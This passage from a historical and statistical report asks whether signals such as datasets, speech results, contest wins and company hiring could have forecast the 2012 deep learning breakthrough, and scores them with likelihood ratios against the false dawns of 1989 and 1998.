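Craig Fields, the agency's deputy director of research, called the programme a gamble. He said it rested on a belief that large networks would do well on large problems, even though small networks had done only modestly on small ones, and he admitted that theory did not support this. Large networks did later do well on photographs, but nobody had a computer that could test this during the programme.

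Funding continued after the first grants ran out. Alspector and Dietterich wrote that DARPA extended the programme to eight years in all, so it must have lasted until about 1996. Other US agencies, the European Community and several European governments also had programmes. Neural networks therefore received years of public money but still failed to take over in the 1990s, though the amount was far less than the headlines had suggested.

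### HNC and Nestor

HNC became very successful. Hecht-Nielsen and Todd Gutschow had worked on neural networks at the aerospace company TRW, and they started HNC with about $500,000 from one of TRW's founders, according to a presentation by HNC's chief executive that Fair Isaac (2002) filed with the US securities regulator. In 1989 HNC was selling circuit boards that ran neural networks on personal computers. The chief executive said that in 1992 it "stumbled upon" the idea of detecting credit card fraud. Its program, Falcon, scored each transaction's risk of fraud before the bank approved it.

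By 2002 Falcon covered more than 400 million cards, and HNC still relied mainly on neural networks. HNC's revenue had grown by 44% a year since the company went public in 1995. Its rival Fair Isaac agreed to buy it for about $706 million in shares, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fair Isaac to Buy Rival HNC Software*.

Nestor's record was much weaker. In 1989 it looked at least as promising as HNC, with networks that checked signatures, read handwritten amounts on cheques, screened mortgage applications and identified aircraft. *NESTOR Reports Results* in Pen-Based Computing, probably from the 1990s, shows that it had raised only $1.18 million from private investors and was looking for more. The Wall Street Transcript (2002) reported that by 2001 it had committed to red-light cameras.

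Neither company's record was a reliable guide to the prospects of neural networks. HNC grew fastest in the years when most researchers were moving to support vector machines, so its success did not mean that a shift toward neural networks was near. Nestor was selling much the same technology as HNC, so its troubles don't show that neural networks were a poor method. HNC may have done better simply because it found a problem where a small network was enough and every percentage point of accuracy saved banks money.

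### The cheque readers and the AT&T team

AT&T had its own research team. According to Understanding AI, Yann LeCun joined the company's Bell Laboratories in 1988, after a year with Hinton in Toronto, and developed the network used in NCR's cheque readers there. The system at one point read more than a tenth of US cheques, and was used far more widely than anything MIT Lincoln Laboratory had found in 1988, apart from the telephone device.

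The team broke up after this success. In 1996, the year NCR introduced the machines, AT&T split into three companies for reasons unrelated to the network's accuracy. NCR, which was selling the network, became independent, and most of Bell Laboratories went to the equipment maker Lucent. LeCun's group stayed with AT&T, where much of its work turned to compressing scanned documents, and in 2003 he moved to New York University. The resulting decline in AT&T's neural network staff could have been mistaken for a failure of the method.

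There seems to be no count of neural network companies for 1993 or 1998, so the signal can't be scored for the end of 1998. DARPA's programme had ended and ordinary processors had overtaken the special chips, which suggests a decline. But HNC was growing quickly, and banks were still buying cheque readers.

### Company projects from 2009 to August 2012

Industry interest looked much smaller before the 2012 breakthrough. Hinton recalled that when he presented his group's speech results at a conference in 2009, he told a thousand machine learning researchers to buy graphics cards from Nvidia, the leading maker. He then asked Nvidia for a free card, and it refused. Downloads of CUDA, the software that lets researchers run their own programs on those cards, peaked in 2009 and fell for the next three years. Nvidia had more to gain from neural networks than almost any other company, but it apparently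 didn't see them as an important market yet.

A few students made the most important moves into industry. George Dahl went from Toronto to Microsoft as an intern and built the voice search system described earlier. Two others from Hinton's group, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and Navdeep Jaitly, worked at IBM and Google. In 2011, Google started a deep learning project led by Jeff Dean, Greg Corrado and Andrew Ng.

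In June 2012, researchers from Google and Stanford presented a nine-layer network with a billion connections, which they had trained for three days on the large cluster described earlier. Communications of the ACM reported that it learned to recognise faces from 10 million unlabelled images.

| Date | Move | When an outsider could have known |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | DARPA starts its deep learning programme | 2009 |
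| 2010 | Dahl works at Microsoft | April 2011, when his paper appeared |
| By 2011 | Mohamed works at IBM | When joint papers appeared |
| 2011 | Jaitly works at Google | Unclear |
| 2011 | Google starts its deep learning project | June 2012, for most people |
| June 2012 | Google and Stanford present the face experiment | June 2012 |
| March 2013 | Google buys Hinton's company | Too late to count |

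Hinton and his students set up their company after AlexNet's win, hoping that a large technology firm would buy it in order to hire them. Google bought it for $44 million. Histories often cite the purchase as proof that industry recognised deep learning early, but it was a response to the result that the test is meant to predict, so it would have to be left out even if it had happened sooner.

The signal was probably present by August 2012, but the baseline is uncertain. Microsoft already employed neural network researchers in 2006, including some of those who first trained convolutional networks on graphics cards, and Fair Isaac was presumably still selling Falcon, its neural network product. If the count includes every company that used neural networks in a product, three interns and one new project may not have raised it noticeably.

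### Whether more interest is a bad sign

Neural networks would have looked more promising in 1989 than in 2012 to anyone judging by the number of companies. The 1988 neural network conference had about twice as many participants as the audience Hinton remembered in 2009, even though that audience included researchers on every kind of machine learning. The comparison is rough, since "a thousand" was probably a round number, but the 1988 conference was still clearly larger.

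There may have been many neural network companies in the 1980s partly because starting one was cheap. Tom Schwartz, a consultant, told Freundlich that 99% of what people called neural networks were simulations on ordinary computers. A founder needed a personal computer, some software and a willing customer. Garfinkel described one start-up whose network screened loan applications and another that was developing a robot to put chocolates in boxes. The number of such companies reflects how many people had hopes for the method, and hopes were also high before the revivals that failed.

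Low interest in neural networks was not a reliable sign that a shift was coming. Interest was low in 2003, and no shift followed within five years. Quiet years are common and shifts are rare, so a forecaster who bet on neural networks whenever companies ignored them would usually have been wrong. A boom may still do harm if it brings in money before computers are fast enough and the disappointment drives people away. Something like this may have happened around 1990.

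The number of companies is close to useless as a signal. The signal was present in 1989 and before the shift, and 1998 is unscored, so Laplace's rule gives a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. The ratio would be 1.3 if the signal was absent in 1998 and 0.9 if it was present.

### Companies that replaced their own systems

How companies used neural networks may be more informative than how many were interested in them. A company with a working product knows how often that product fails on customers' data. Replacing it costs money, and the engineers who built it have reasons to resist. If the company compares the product with a neural network and switches, the network has passed a harder test than a start-up's demonstration. The comparison also answers Feynman's question about other techniques.

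In the best-documented 1980s comparison between a neural network and a commercial product, the product performed better. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained the network, NETtalk, to turn English text into speech sounds. It took in seven letters at a time and output the sound for the middle one. Olazaran reported that it reached 95% accuracy on the text it had trained on and 78% on new text from the same speaker. Digital Equipment Corporation already sold the competing product, DECtalk, which did the same job with hand-written rules.

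Supporters of NETtalk replied that it had taken a summer to develop, while DECtalk had taken about 15 years. Dennis Klatt, whose research DECtalk was based on, objected that the comparable part of his system had taken only three years. Both arguments were about how fast the method might improve, but accuracy mattered more to a company choosing a product that year. Nobody developed NETtalk into a commercial system.

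Other comparisons from the time used people as the standard. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported that Nestor's program was as good as the best human loan officer at spotting bad risks. The president of the loan-screening start-up that Garfinkel described said his program made mistakes much less often than people. Even if both claims were true, a simple statistical formula might have done just as well.

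The cheque readers are harder to classify. Banks bought them and used them every day, which is stronger evidence than a demonstration. But they mainly replaced clerks who typed in the amounts, so the network did not have to outperform an existing program. Falcon may be a better example, because banks presumably had some way of detecting fraud before 1992. Comparing fraud losses before and after Falcon was introduced would not show whether the network was better, since a bank that buys any new system is likely to pay more attention to fraud.

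Microsoft's speech researchers had a clearer reason to switch to deep networks, which had beaten the researchers' own tuned recogniser. The networks then seem to have reached products quickly. Apparently by the summer of 2012, Microsoft had put one into a service that searches recordings for spoken words, and Google had put one into the voice search of a new Android release. The dates of the public announcements need checking, because Google's came only a few weeks before the cut-off.

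If those dates are correct and neither earlier episode has a comparable case, the likelihood ratio for this signal is 2.7. Counting Falcon or the cheque readers as replacements would lower it to 1.3. Counting the telephone device of the 1980s as well would lower it to 0.9, though that device was a single neuron and so is very weak evidence about networks with many layers. Both replacements in 2012 were in speech, so they were at best indirect evidence about photographs. This measure, like training time on GPUs, was chosen with hindsight, so both belong in a separate list.

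As with contests, failures often go unreported. Some companies may have tested neural networks in 1990 and kept their existing methods without reporting the result, and others may have switched to neural networks without announcing it.

### Counting hires before online job records

Sources disagree on even basic facts about the 1980s boom. Olazaran wrote that 1,500 people attended the 1987 San Diego conference, while MIT Lincoln Laboratory put attendance at almost 2,000. The number of companies depends on the definition. Olazaran counted 25 vendors at that conference, Freundlich wrote of more than 100 companies "working on" neural networks, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation wrote of hundreds of new ones without naming a source.

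Hiring is harder still to measure, because no public database recorded job advertisements in 1989 or 1998. Job titles would not have shown much anyway. Widrow wrote that employees at many companies met to study neural networks at lunch or after work, not as company business. A survey of interest would have included these people, but a count of neural network jobs would not. Dahl was only an intern in 2010, so a count of permanent staff would have missed one of the most important moves of the period.

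Author affiliations are probably the best substitute. The NIPS conference has met every year since 1987, so it covers all three episodes, and its printed proceedings list each author's employer. Someone could count the companies with at least one neural network paper in each volume and compare the figures for 1989, 1998 and 2011. They would have to sort the papers by method, because the conference turned largely to other techniques in between. The count would miss companies that kept their neural network research secret for commercial advantage.

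## What researchers and forecasters said at the time

The five signals in the test come from later accounts of the breakthrough. Statements and forecasts printed before it can show which signals people trusted at the time, because their wording hasn't changed since. Hindsight bias can still affect which ones someone looks for and how generously they read them.

### How to collect forecasts fairly

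A forecast is usable if its original text survives, its date is provable, and it makes a claim that could turn out false, such as "nobody will use large neural networks in 2005." Statements like "neural networks have great potential" don't qualify because no outcome could prove them false.

The collection must also include misses. The blog post *On ICML 2011* (2011) put attendance at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's two main meetings, at over 700. Suppose each of 700 people had a 1% chance of publicly forecasting a takeover by neural networks, whatever the evidence. The chance of at least one such forecast would be

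$$1 - 0.99^{700} \approx 99.9\%$$

A historian who looked for a correct forecast would almost certainly find one, so finding one is not evidence of foresight. A better method is to choose the publications and years in advance, such as every post on one machine learning blog from 2009 to August 2012, and record every forecast about any method. The best-known statements about neural networks were not collected this way, so the share that proved correct does not show how accurate forecasters were.

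Later summaries can also make a wrong forecast look right. Popular Science reprinted Freundlich's 1989 article for its 150th anniversary, and Bill Gourgey wrote in a new introduction that her reporting gave one of the most comprehensive insights into the next two decades of AI. Neural networks were out of favour for much of that time, and under the five-year window her article belongs to a false dawn.

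### Forecasts from the late 1980s

Freundlich reported that the DARPA study expected networks to approach the complexity of a bee's nervous system by about 1993. Such networks would be able to detect stealth aircraft, watch battlefields and recognise targets with several kinds of sensor. She also listed self-navigating tanks, face recognition and computer bond traders among the hopes for the technology.

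DARPA's forecast, "could approach the complexity of a bee", is almost too vague to be wrong, but a later estimate allows a rough check. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) compared a self-driving vehicle that ran 100 million instructions per second (100 MIPS) to a housefly with 100,000 neurons. A honeybee has roughly a million neurons, so by that measure an advanced robot still had only about a tenth of a bee's capacity several years after the deadline. Supercomputers were much faster, though, so the forecast clearly missed only if DARPA meant hardware small enough to put in a weapon. Craig Fields's remark to Freundlich that bees were "pretty smart compared with smart weapons" suggests that DARPA did mean such hardware.

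### Bets and doubts in the 1990s

In 1995 Larry Jackel, who headed LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories, made two bets with his colleague Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines. Hinton showed a copy of the written bets in *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture from his 2012 online course.

Jackel bet that by 2000 researchers would have a theory of why large networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that they would not, on the condition that he would still win if he found the theory himself. He also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

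Hinton judged both men wrong. Taken literally, Vapnik's second bet would be lost if even one bank still used a large network. It was much better as a forecast about researchers. Hinton said in the same lecture that most serious machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s. Neither man bet on whether networks would replace other methods, and a theory would not have settled that question.

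The statistician Breiman (1995) was sceptical on more practical grounds. He called networks trained with backpropagation the "current panacea" of machine learning, by which he meant a fad. Neural networks at the Mayo Clinic had correctly classified 95% of a test set of images of healthy and diseased bones, and he got 96% in quick runs with a decision tree. The one-point difference may be chance, but he had compared the network with an alternative on the same data, which few enthusiasts of the 1980s had done. His doubts were sound for the problems of 1995, but they were no guide to how networks would perform on problems a thousand times larger.

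Moravec's forecast was about hardware. He started with the retina, which seems to make about a million detections of edges and movement ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain would take

$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 \times 10^5 = 10^{14} \text{ instructions per second}$$

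or 100 million MIPS. From past trends he expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. The online copy now carries the name of a journal that had a different title in 1998, but Bostrom (1998), in *ANNOUNCEMENT*, sent the abstract to a mailing list on 23 March of that year, well before the cut-off.

Moravec's remarks about learning are more relevant here than the date. Programs that read printed text appeared in the late 1980s, when ordinary computers reached about 10 MIPS. These programs relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples came after computers passed 100 MIPS, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything from data. Moravec expected learning to matter more as computers grew more powerful, because large programs have more settings than programmers can adjust by hand. This is close to what happened in computer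 vision in 2013, although he was writing about learning programs in general.

Moravec's estimates imply that cheap machines would have enough computing power to find three-dimensional objects in clutter roughly between 2000 and 2016. He thought this would take 10,000 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of his figure for the brain, or about 13 doublings below it. He gave doubling times of 18 months for the 1980s and 12 months for the late 1990s, so cheap machines would pass 10,000 MIPS between 13 and 20 years before they matched the brain. AlexNet falls within the 2000–2016 range, but that range is wide, and Moravec had in mind robots picking parts out of a bin.

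### The summer of 2011

In July 2011, hunch.net, John Langford's machine learning blog, published a post on the neural network papers at ICML. According to the post, it was perhaps "too early to call", but neural networks seemed to be "making a comeback", with four sessions on them at the conference.

*On ICML 2011* credits the neural network post to Langford, but the author was almost certainly Richard Socher, who had a neural network paper at the conference. Durusau (2011), in *Interesting Neural Network Papers at ICML 2011*, named him ten days later. Langford had also written in *ICML 2011 and the future* that he had invited "Richard" to send a list of papers and that "Hal" had already posted one, probably *The conference(s) post* (hal, 2011) of 6 July. *On ICML 2011* mentioned the neural network post on 15 July, so it most likely appeared between 6 and 15 July. The authorship matters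 because Socher was reporting on the revival of his own method, which made him a less detached witness than Langford would have been.

Socher's evidence was mixed. His own network had beaten an established type of model at labelling every pixel of a photograph with the object it belonged to, a task that he said deep learning researchers had mostly ignored. But he also highlighted findings that single-layer networks worked surprisingly well and that some convolutional designs came close to the best results with random, untrained weights. AlexNet showed the value of training many layers a year later, but a reader at the time could reasonably have concluded from these findings that it was hardly worth the trouble.

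People who liked the same work took different things from it. hal, who wrote about language processing, described Socher's paper as basically about the meaning of phrases, though it also dealt with photographs. In a slightly earlier post on research directions, Langford had called deep learning an interesting open problem and wanted a solution without hand-designed features. He thought learning from all the images in the world would plausibly need "a new approach and new learning algorithms". The 2012 winner used a 26-year-old learning algorithm, though it trained on only a small fraction of the world's images.

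*On ICML 2011* was more accurate about the cause. After talking to others at the conference, its author added that the area was becoming "hot" partly because computers could finally train neural networks for real-world problems. He had little stake in the matter, since he worked on learning theory and admitted he didn't know enough about neural networks.

He also summarised a talk by Hartmut Neven, who worked on image search at Google and had better data than any university. Neven expected that in ten years people would carry a camera that could identify more of their surroundings than they could, including the species of trees. In his summary, he described quantum computing as the technology that might help and did not mention neural networks.

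### How reviewers treated neural networks

Socher remarked that researchers were again using the "once disreputable" word "neural" in place of "deep learning". This supports LeCun's much later recollection, in an interview with Tom Mitchell for the podcast *Machine Learning*, that he and his colleagues adopted the name "deep learning" because people mocked neural networks.

Patrice Simard and his co-authors noted in a 2003 paper that submissions to the NIPS conference with "neural networks" in their titles were more likely to be rejected. This correlation doesn't prove prejudice, because the submissions may have been weaker if the best researchers had moved to other methods. LeCun told Mitchell that NIPS refused to host a deep learning workshop in 2007. The organisers held it anyway with Canadian research money, and hundreds of people came. He said that after the workshop, enough researchers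 knew the subject for papers to get informed reviews at machine learning conferences.

Computer vision researchers took longer to accept neural networks. LeCun gave Mitchell more detail about a rejection, apparently the same one that Krizhevsky and colleagues recalled. He said he had submitted a paper in 2011 on a convolutional network that labelled every pixel of an image, with results as good as any and at 50 times the speed of its nearest rival. All three reviews were very negative, and one reviewer asked why anyone would have a network learn features that could be built in by hand. LeCun wrote to the conference's programme chair that machine learning researchers had no reason to submit papers there, since nobody there could understand them, and that he would tell his students not to bother.

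The paper was probably *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (Farabet, Couprie and colleagues, 2012), which was online by February 2012 and accepted by ICML that year. Farabet and colleagues reported that their system labelled a 320-by-240-pixel image in under a second. An outsider in August 2012 could have read the paper and seen where it appeared, but could not have read the reviews, so LeCun's account of them can't count as evidence in the test.

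Hostile reviews would be as poor a signal as low company interest, since reviewers were unenthusiastic about neural networks in both 2003 and 2011. The reviews are more useful as a warning against asking a field's leaders whether a rival method is about to displace theirs.

### The signals behind each statement

| Date | Who | Claim | Apparent basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | DARPA study | Networks near a bee's complexity in five years | Better hardware | Probably missed |
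| 1995 | Jackel | A theory of large networks by 2000 | Results on large datasets | Wrong |
| 1995 | Vapnik | Nobody using large networks by 2005 | Weak theory | Wrong if taken literally |
| 1995 | Breiman | Networks are a fad | Comparison with a decision tree | Right for over a decade |
| 1998 | Moravec | Brain-level computing in cheap machines in the 2020s | Computing power per dollar | Deadline after all the windows |
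| July 2011 | Socher | Networks "making a comeback" | Conference sessions and test results | Right |
| July 2011 | *On ICML 2011* | Neural networks are becoming "hot" | Computing power | Right |
| July 2011 | Neven | Cameras that know more than their owners in ten years | Progress at Google | Deadline after all the windows |

Computing power was the most commonly cited reason for a neural network revival, both in the 1980s, when the revival faded, and before the breakthrough of 2012. In 1989, Freundlich attributed the revival of that decade to cheap memory, greater computing power and better learning rules. *On ICML 2011* gave nearly the same explanation 22 years later. It was right, but a reader who remembered 1989 had good reason to ask for numbers, such as how long it would take to train a network on photographs.

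None of the statements from 2011 relied on the speech results or the contest wins, partly because Microsoft's Switchboard paper and the traffic sign final came a month later. But Microsoft's voice search results were online by April, and a convolutional network had won the Chinese handwriting contest in May. The signals that look strongest in retrospect may not have reached people outside those specialties yet.

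### Whether anyone forecast a takeover of vision

None of these people predicted that neural networks would become the usual method for recognising objects, let alone within five years. "Making a comeback" was a forecast of progress, and it would have been just as true if only a third of papers had ended up using them.

LeCun came closest to predicting the breakthrough. In slides for a March 2009 talk, he called learning features, instead of designing them by hand, "the next frontier" (LeCun 2009). He was right about the change but gave no date. In 2010 he was still asking whether researchers could find learning methods that solve problems such as vision from end to end (LeCun 2010). Neither statement could be proved wrong, so they earn little credit as forecasts, and gwern's complaint that there was no graph to believe applies to both.

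*Deep Learning 2012*, written after AlexNet had won, lists a contest victory, speech recognition, industry support and gains in image recognition as signs of a rare breakout. Even so, it goes only as far as calling deep learning "undeniably worth investigating" for applications with a lot of data. Hinton was more confident, telling Markoff in November 2012 that the approach would keep improving as people made it bigger and faster, and that there was "no looking back now". Both statements came after AlexNet's win, so they don't show whether anyone recognized the breakthrough in advance.

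### Whether the optimists of 2011 had always been optimists

Optimism doesn't help predict which revival will succeed when it comes from people who are optimistic about every revival, and Hinton and LeCun are the obvious examples. Hinton told Communications of the ACM that people had thought he was "completely crazy" to work on neural networks, and LeCun told Mitchell that by graduate school it was "pretty clear" to him that they were the way to go. If both would have said the same things in 1989 as in 2011, their optimism has a likelihood ratio of 1.

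LeCun's choice of work did vary, however. He was building neural networks in 1989, had turned to image compression by 1998, and had been back at neural networks for years by 2009. If his working on them is treated as a signal, it appeared during one failed revival and again before the breakthrough. That gives a ratio of 1.3, which is meaningless, and the break-up of AT&T partly explains his changes of work.

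The long-time optimists were also partly wrong about how success would come. In his 2009 slides, LeCun asked how to use unlabelled data, "which is plentiful". He told Mitchell that he, Hinton and Bengio had been obsessed with learning from such data, but that doing so turned out to be unnecessary. An outsider who trusted them in 2009 would have backed the right family of methods, but might have dismissed ImageNet, with its millions of labels, as a detour.

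Better evidence would come from someone who wrote in the 1990s that neural networks were a dead end, then wrote in 2011 that they were not and explained why. The vision researchers who switched to neural networks in 2013 had already seen AlexNet win, so their change of mind is weaker evidence about the earlier signals.

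## Scoring the signals together

A forecaster can combine the readings for the five signals into one probability. The scores, likelihood ratios and probabilities below are this report's own calculations, except those credited to a named work.

### The full table

Each cell is scored against the threshold fixed in advance. "Not measurable" means that records are missing or that the reading depends on a document nobody has checked yet.

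| Signal | End of 1989 | End of 1998 | End of 2009 | End of 2011 | End of August 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | Not measurable: no yearly prices | Not measurable: no yearly prices | Not measurable: no yearly prices | Not measurable: no yearly prices | Not measurable: no yearly prices |
| Labelled datasets | Not measurable: no figure for 1984 | Absent: 5.5-fold in nine years | Present: ImageNet, 3.2 million images | Present: about 14 million images | Present: about 14 million images |
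| Speech recognition | Absent: small vocabularies | Not measurable: second group unconfirmed | Absent: slight lead, on phones only | Present: Microsoft and Mikolov's group | Present: same two groups |
| Contest wins | Not measurable: few open contests | Absent: no known win from 1996 to 1998 | Absent: handwriting only | Present: characters and road signs | Present: cell boundaries as well |
| Company hiring | Present: over 100 companies | Not measurable: no count | Not measurable: no count | Not measurable: one known intern | Present, probably: new Google project |

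Eleven of the 25 cells are not measurable, including six of the ten for the two false dawns, where gaps do the most harm. No signal has a reading for both false dawns, so none can reach the maximum ratio of 2.7.

Datasets, speech and contests each get a ratio of 2, because each was present before the breakthrough and absent in the one earlier revival where it can be scored. Hiring gets 1, since it was also present in 1989. Computing power has no readings, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

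If the signals were independent, the combined ratio would be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Someone who initially gave a shift a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, would raise those odds to 8 to 9, a probability of 47%.

The blank cells could change this result a lot. The false-dawn columns have four, not counting computing power. The result would fall to 19% if old records showed that all four signals were present, and rise to 74% if they showed that all four were absent. A few days in a library with conference papers and trade directories from the 1980s and 1990s would probably improve the estimate more than any refinement of the method.

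### Crude and sharper versions

The evidence suggests these sharper signals as well as the cruder ones that most popular accounts of the breakthrough use, such as "computers got faster" or "companies were interested".

| Signal | Crude version | Ratio | Sharper version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Computers got cheaper: true in all three episodes | 0.9 | An AlexNet-sized network trains in about a week: only from 2011 | 2.7 |
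| Datasets | The largest collection grew: also true in the 1990s | 1 | A network's errors fall faster than a rival's as images are added: no published comparison | none |
| Speech | A network improved a recogniser: also true in the 1990s | 1.3 | A network replaced the mixtures and cut a tuned rival's errors by a fifth: only from August 2011 | 2.7 |
| Contests | A network came first: also true in 1992 | 1 | Competing groups got the same gain with their own programs: also true of the 1990s speech hybrids | 1.3 |
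| Hiring | More companies were involved: also true in 1989 | 1 | A company replaced its own working system: apparently only in 2012 | 2.7 |

Together, the crude versions of the signals have a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which raises a 10% chance to only 12%. The ratios for the four sharper versions that can be scored multiply to about 25, which raises the same 10% chance to 74%.

Repetition by competitors scores lower than one might expect, because several groups also worked on speech hybrids in the 1990s. Its ratio would rise from 1.3 to 2 if we counted only repetition within contests, such as New York University's result on traffic signs.

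The replacement signal is the least certain of the signals with a ratio of 2.7. Counting HNC's fraud detector or the cheque readers as replacements would lower the combined probability to 58%.

Hindsight partly shaped all the sharper versions, so the 74% is weak evidence of how well a forecaster would have done in 2012. These versions are better treated as hypotheses to test on other technologies. The failure of the crude versions is a more reliable finding, because nobody chose them to produce that result.

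### Shared causes

How much several signals add to one another depends on whether they are really separate evidence. For two signals $A$ and $B$, the exact combined ratio is

$$\text{LR}(A, B) = \frac{P(A \mid \text{shift})}{P(A \mid \text{no shift})} \times \frac{P(B \mid A, \text{shift})}{P(B \mid A, \text{no shift})}$$

The second fraction measures how much $B$ adds once $A$ is known. If cheap GPUs caused both, and $B$ occurs whenever $A$ does, the fraction is 1 and $B$ adds nothing.

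One signal with a likelihood ratio of 2.7 raises a 10% chance to 23%. Five independent signals of that strength multiply the odds by 135 and raise the chance to 94%. If all five reflect cheap GPUs, however, they count as one signal and the chance stays at 23%.

Most of the signals from 2011 and 2012 seem to go back to GPUs. The Lugano laboratory trained its contest winners on them, and Dahl's speech network would have taken months to train without one. The companies then replaced their speech recognisers because of results like his, and took on students who knew how to get them. Training time, speech, contests and replacement therefore look more like one chain of events than four separate pieces of evidence.

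ImageNet is the main exception, since it depended on the web and would have existed without GPUs. If the scored signals reflect two causes, GPUs and the web, the combined likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 = 4, which raises a 10% chance to 31%.

A forecaster could have learned something from the speech and contest results that the price of graphics cards did not show, though it is hard to say how much. A GPU makes a large network trainable but doesn't make it accurate. Support vector machines had a fast GPU program from 2008, but it led to no comparable run of contest wins.

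The starting probability matters about as much as the treatment of shared causes.

| Starting probability | One signal with a ratio of 2.7 | Five independent signals of 2.7 | Full table, all independent | Full table, two causes | Sharper versions, all independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 73% | 14% | 8% | 34% |
| 10% | 23% | 94% | 47% | 31% | 74% |
| 30% | 53% | 98% | 77% | 63% | 92% |

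If the starting probability of a shift is 30%, one good signal makes it more likely than not. At 10% it takes three independent signals, and at 2% it takes four.

The low starting value is plausible. In *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, Gracia (2026) found that the yearly number of papers triples within three years and reaches at least 100 for about 1.4% of medical topics. Taking over a field is presumably rarer, although neural networks in 2012 were not a topic picked at random.

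A more basic objection to multiplying the ratios at all is that they come from the same three episodes. All the signals appearing together can be treated as one signal, which appeared before one shift and in neither false dawn. Laplace's rule gives such a signal a ratio of 2.7, however many parts it has. Any higher figure depends on assuming that the signals are independent, which three episodes can't test. The historical record alone therefore supports no more than 23%, and even that requires filling in the blank cells favourably.

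### Moving the dates and dropping episodes

Absent signals should count too. A signal with a ratio of 2 when present has a ratio of one half when absent. If the signals are independent and the starting probability is 10%, applying this to each column gives 5% at the end of 1989, 3% at the end of 1998, 5% at the end of 2009, and 47% at the end of 2011 and in August 2012.

The 2009 figure is a miss, because a shift did follow within five years. Only the dataset signal had appeared by then.

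Moving either of the two early cut-offs by a year in either direction changes no cell. Moving the end-of-2009 cut-off a year earlier excludes ImageNet and lowers the probability to about 1%. Moving it a year later changes nothing, because traditional methods won the 2010 Chinese handwriting contest and Microsoft had not yet published its speech results.

Moving the cut-off from the end of 2011 to the end of 2010 lowers the probability from 47% to 5%. The difference comes from two changes that came in August 2011, with the Switchboard paper and the traffic sign final. A forecaster could therefore have seen the higher probability about 13 months before AlexNet won, but one who checked the signals once a year, in July, would have seen it only about two months before.

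Choosing other dates does not make computing a distinguishing signal either, because Sevilla and colleagues found no noticeable jump in training compute where the older trend meets the newer one.

A larger change to the 1990s cut-off could affect the scores. A cut-off at the end of 1994 would include the Santa Fe competition and the government's character recognition comparisons, which might be enough to count the contest signal as present in a revival that did not last. The end of 1998 suits LeNet-5, but it happens to fall in a quiet period for contests, which makes 2012 look more distinctive.

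Dropping an episode lowers the 47% figure more than moving a date does. Without the late 1980s, the speech and hiring signals have no earlier failed revival to be compared with, and the figure falls to 31%. Without the 1990s, the same is true of the dataset and contest signals, and it falls to 18%.

The fairest version of the exercise leaves out the 2012 episode, because a forecaster in August 2012 did not know how it would end. With no shift left in the record, Laplace's rule gives every signal a 50% chance of appearing before a shift. The ratios for datasets, speech and contests fall to 1.5, the ratio for hiring falls to 0.75, and the resulting probability is 22%. That is about twice the starting probability, which might justify a closer look at neural networks but not a large bet on them.

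### Support vector machines in the 1990s

If these signals generally indicate that one method will displace another, they should also work for methods other than neural networks. Support vector machines are a good test because they took over much of machine learning without a surge in hardware. The end of 1998 is a natural cut-off because support vector machines were near the height of their popularity five years later.

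The feature *Support vector machines* (1998) called support vector machines an "interesting new racehorse in the Machine Learning stable" and reported that they gave the best results in Sue Dumais's work on sorting texts into categories. In *Simple Learning Algorithms for Training Support Vector Machines*, probably from about the same time, Campbell and Cristianini called them highly effective on many real datasets but wrote that they had "failed to establish themselves" as common tools.

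The signals perform badly here, because two absences lower the estimated chance of success from 10% to 3% for a method that was about to succeed. The dataset signal was absent for every method in 1998. The neighbouring-field signal was also absent. Text classification can stand in for speech, but the results came from one researcher, and the threshold requires two independent groups. No count is available for contests or hiring.

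The sharper versions of the signals would not have helped much with support vector machines. Training one never needed a hardware breakthrough, so there was no moment when it became practical. On MNIST, the best variant only matched LeNet-5, so it did not beat a tuned rival.

The test leaves out how easy a method is to use. Campbell and Cristianini attributed the slow uptake of support vector machines partly to the difficulty of writing the program, which normally needed a specialist optimisation package. They offered simple step-by-step algorithms that still reached the best solution. By 2000, Bennett and Campbell's tutorial *Support Vector Machines: Hype or Hallelujah?* described the method as increasingly popular. Ease of use may also have mattered in 2013, when several ImageNet teams built on Krizhevsky's published code. The time a competent newcomer needs to get a method running might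 be a better signal than some of the five.

The dataset row also looks less useful here because the same reading in the same year preceded both a neural network revival that didn't last and a takeover by support vector machines. At most it could help predict a shift to methods that need a lot of data.

Counting support vector machines as a second shift in the record lowers the ratios for datasets and speech from 2 to 1.5 each, which reduces the combined probability for 2012 from 47% to 33%.

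### Hierarchical temporal memory

The opposite check needs a method that attracted attention but did not take over, such as hierarchical temporal memory. This learning method is based on a theory of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, and emphasises patterns that unfold over time. Jeff Hawkins, who had co-founded the handheld computer company Palm, promoted it through his company Numenta. He founded Numenta with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George in February 2005, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Numenta*.

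In March 2007 Numenta released a free development platform and source code for its algorithms. Slashdot's *Jeff Hawkins' Cortex Sim Platform Available* (2007) described a demonstration in which an early version recognised handwritten letters and told stick-figure dogs from stick-figure cats. This was a modest result, since Bell Laboratories had been reading digits from real mail 18 years earlier. The demonstration also didn't include a comparison with any rival method on the same images.

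At the end of 2009 the crude signals were favourable for hierarchical temporal memory. Computers were cheaper, ImageNet had appeared, and a company had been founded to sell the method. The fixed thresholds work better here, and result in a probability of 5%, because none of the contest winners discussed earlier used the method and it had no known lead in speech. Convolutional networks then took over object recognition. Hawkins was still unpersuaded, and told The Register (2014) that deep learning might be "the greatest thing in the world, but it's not a brain theory".

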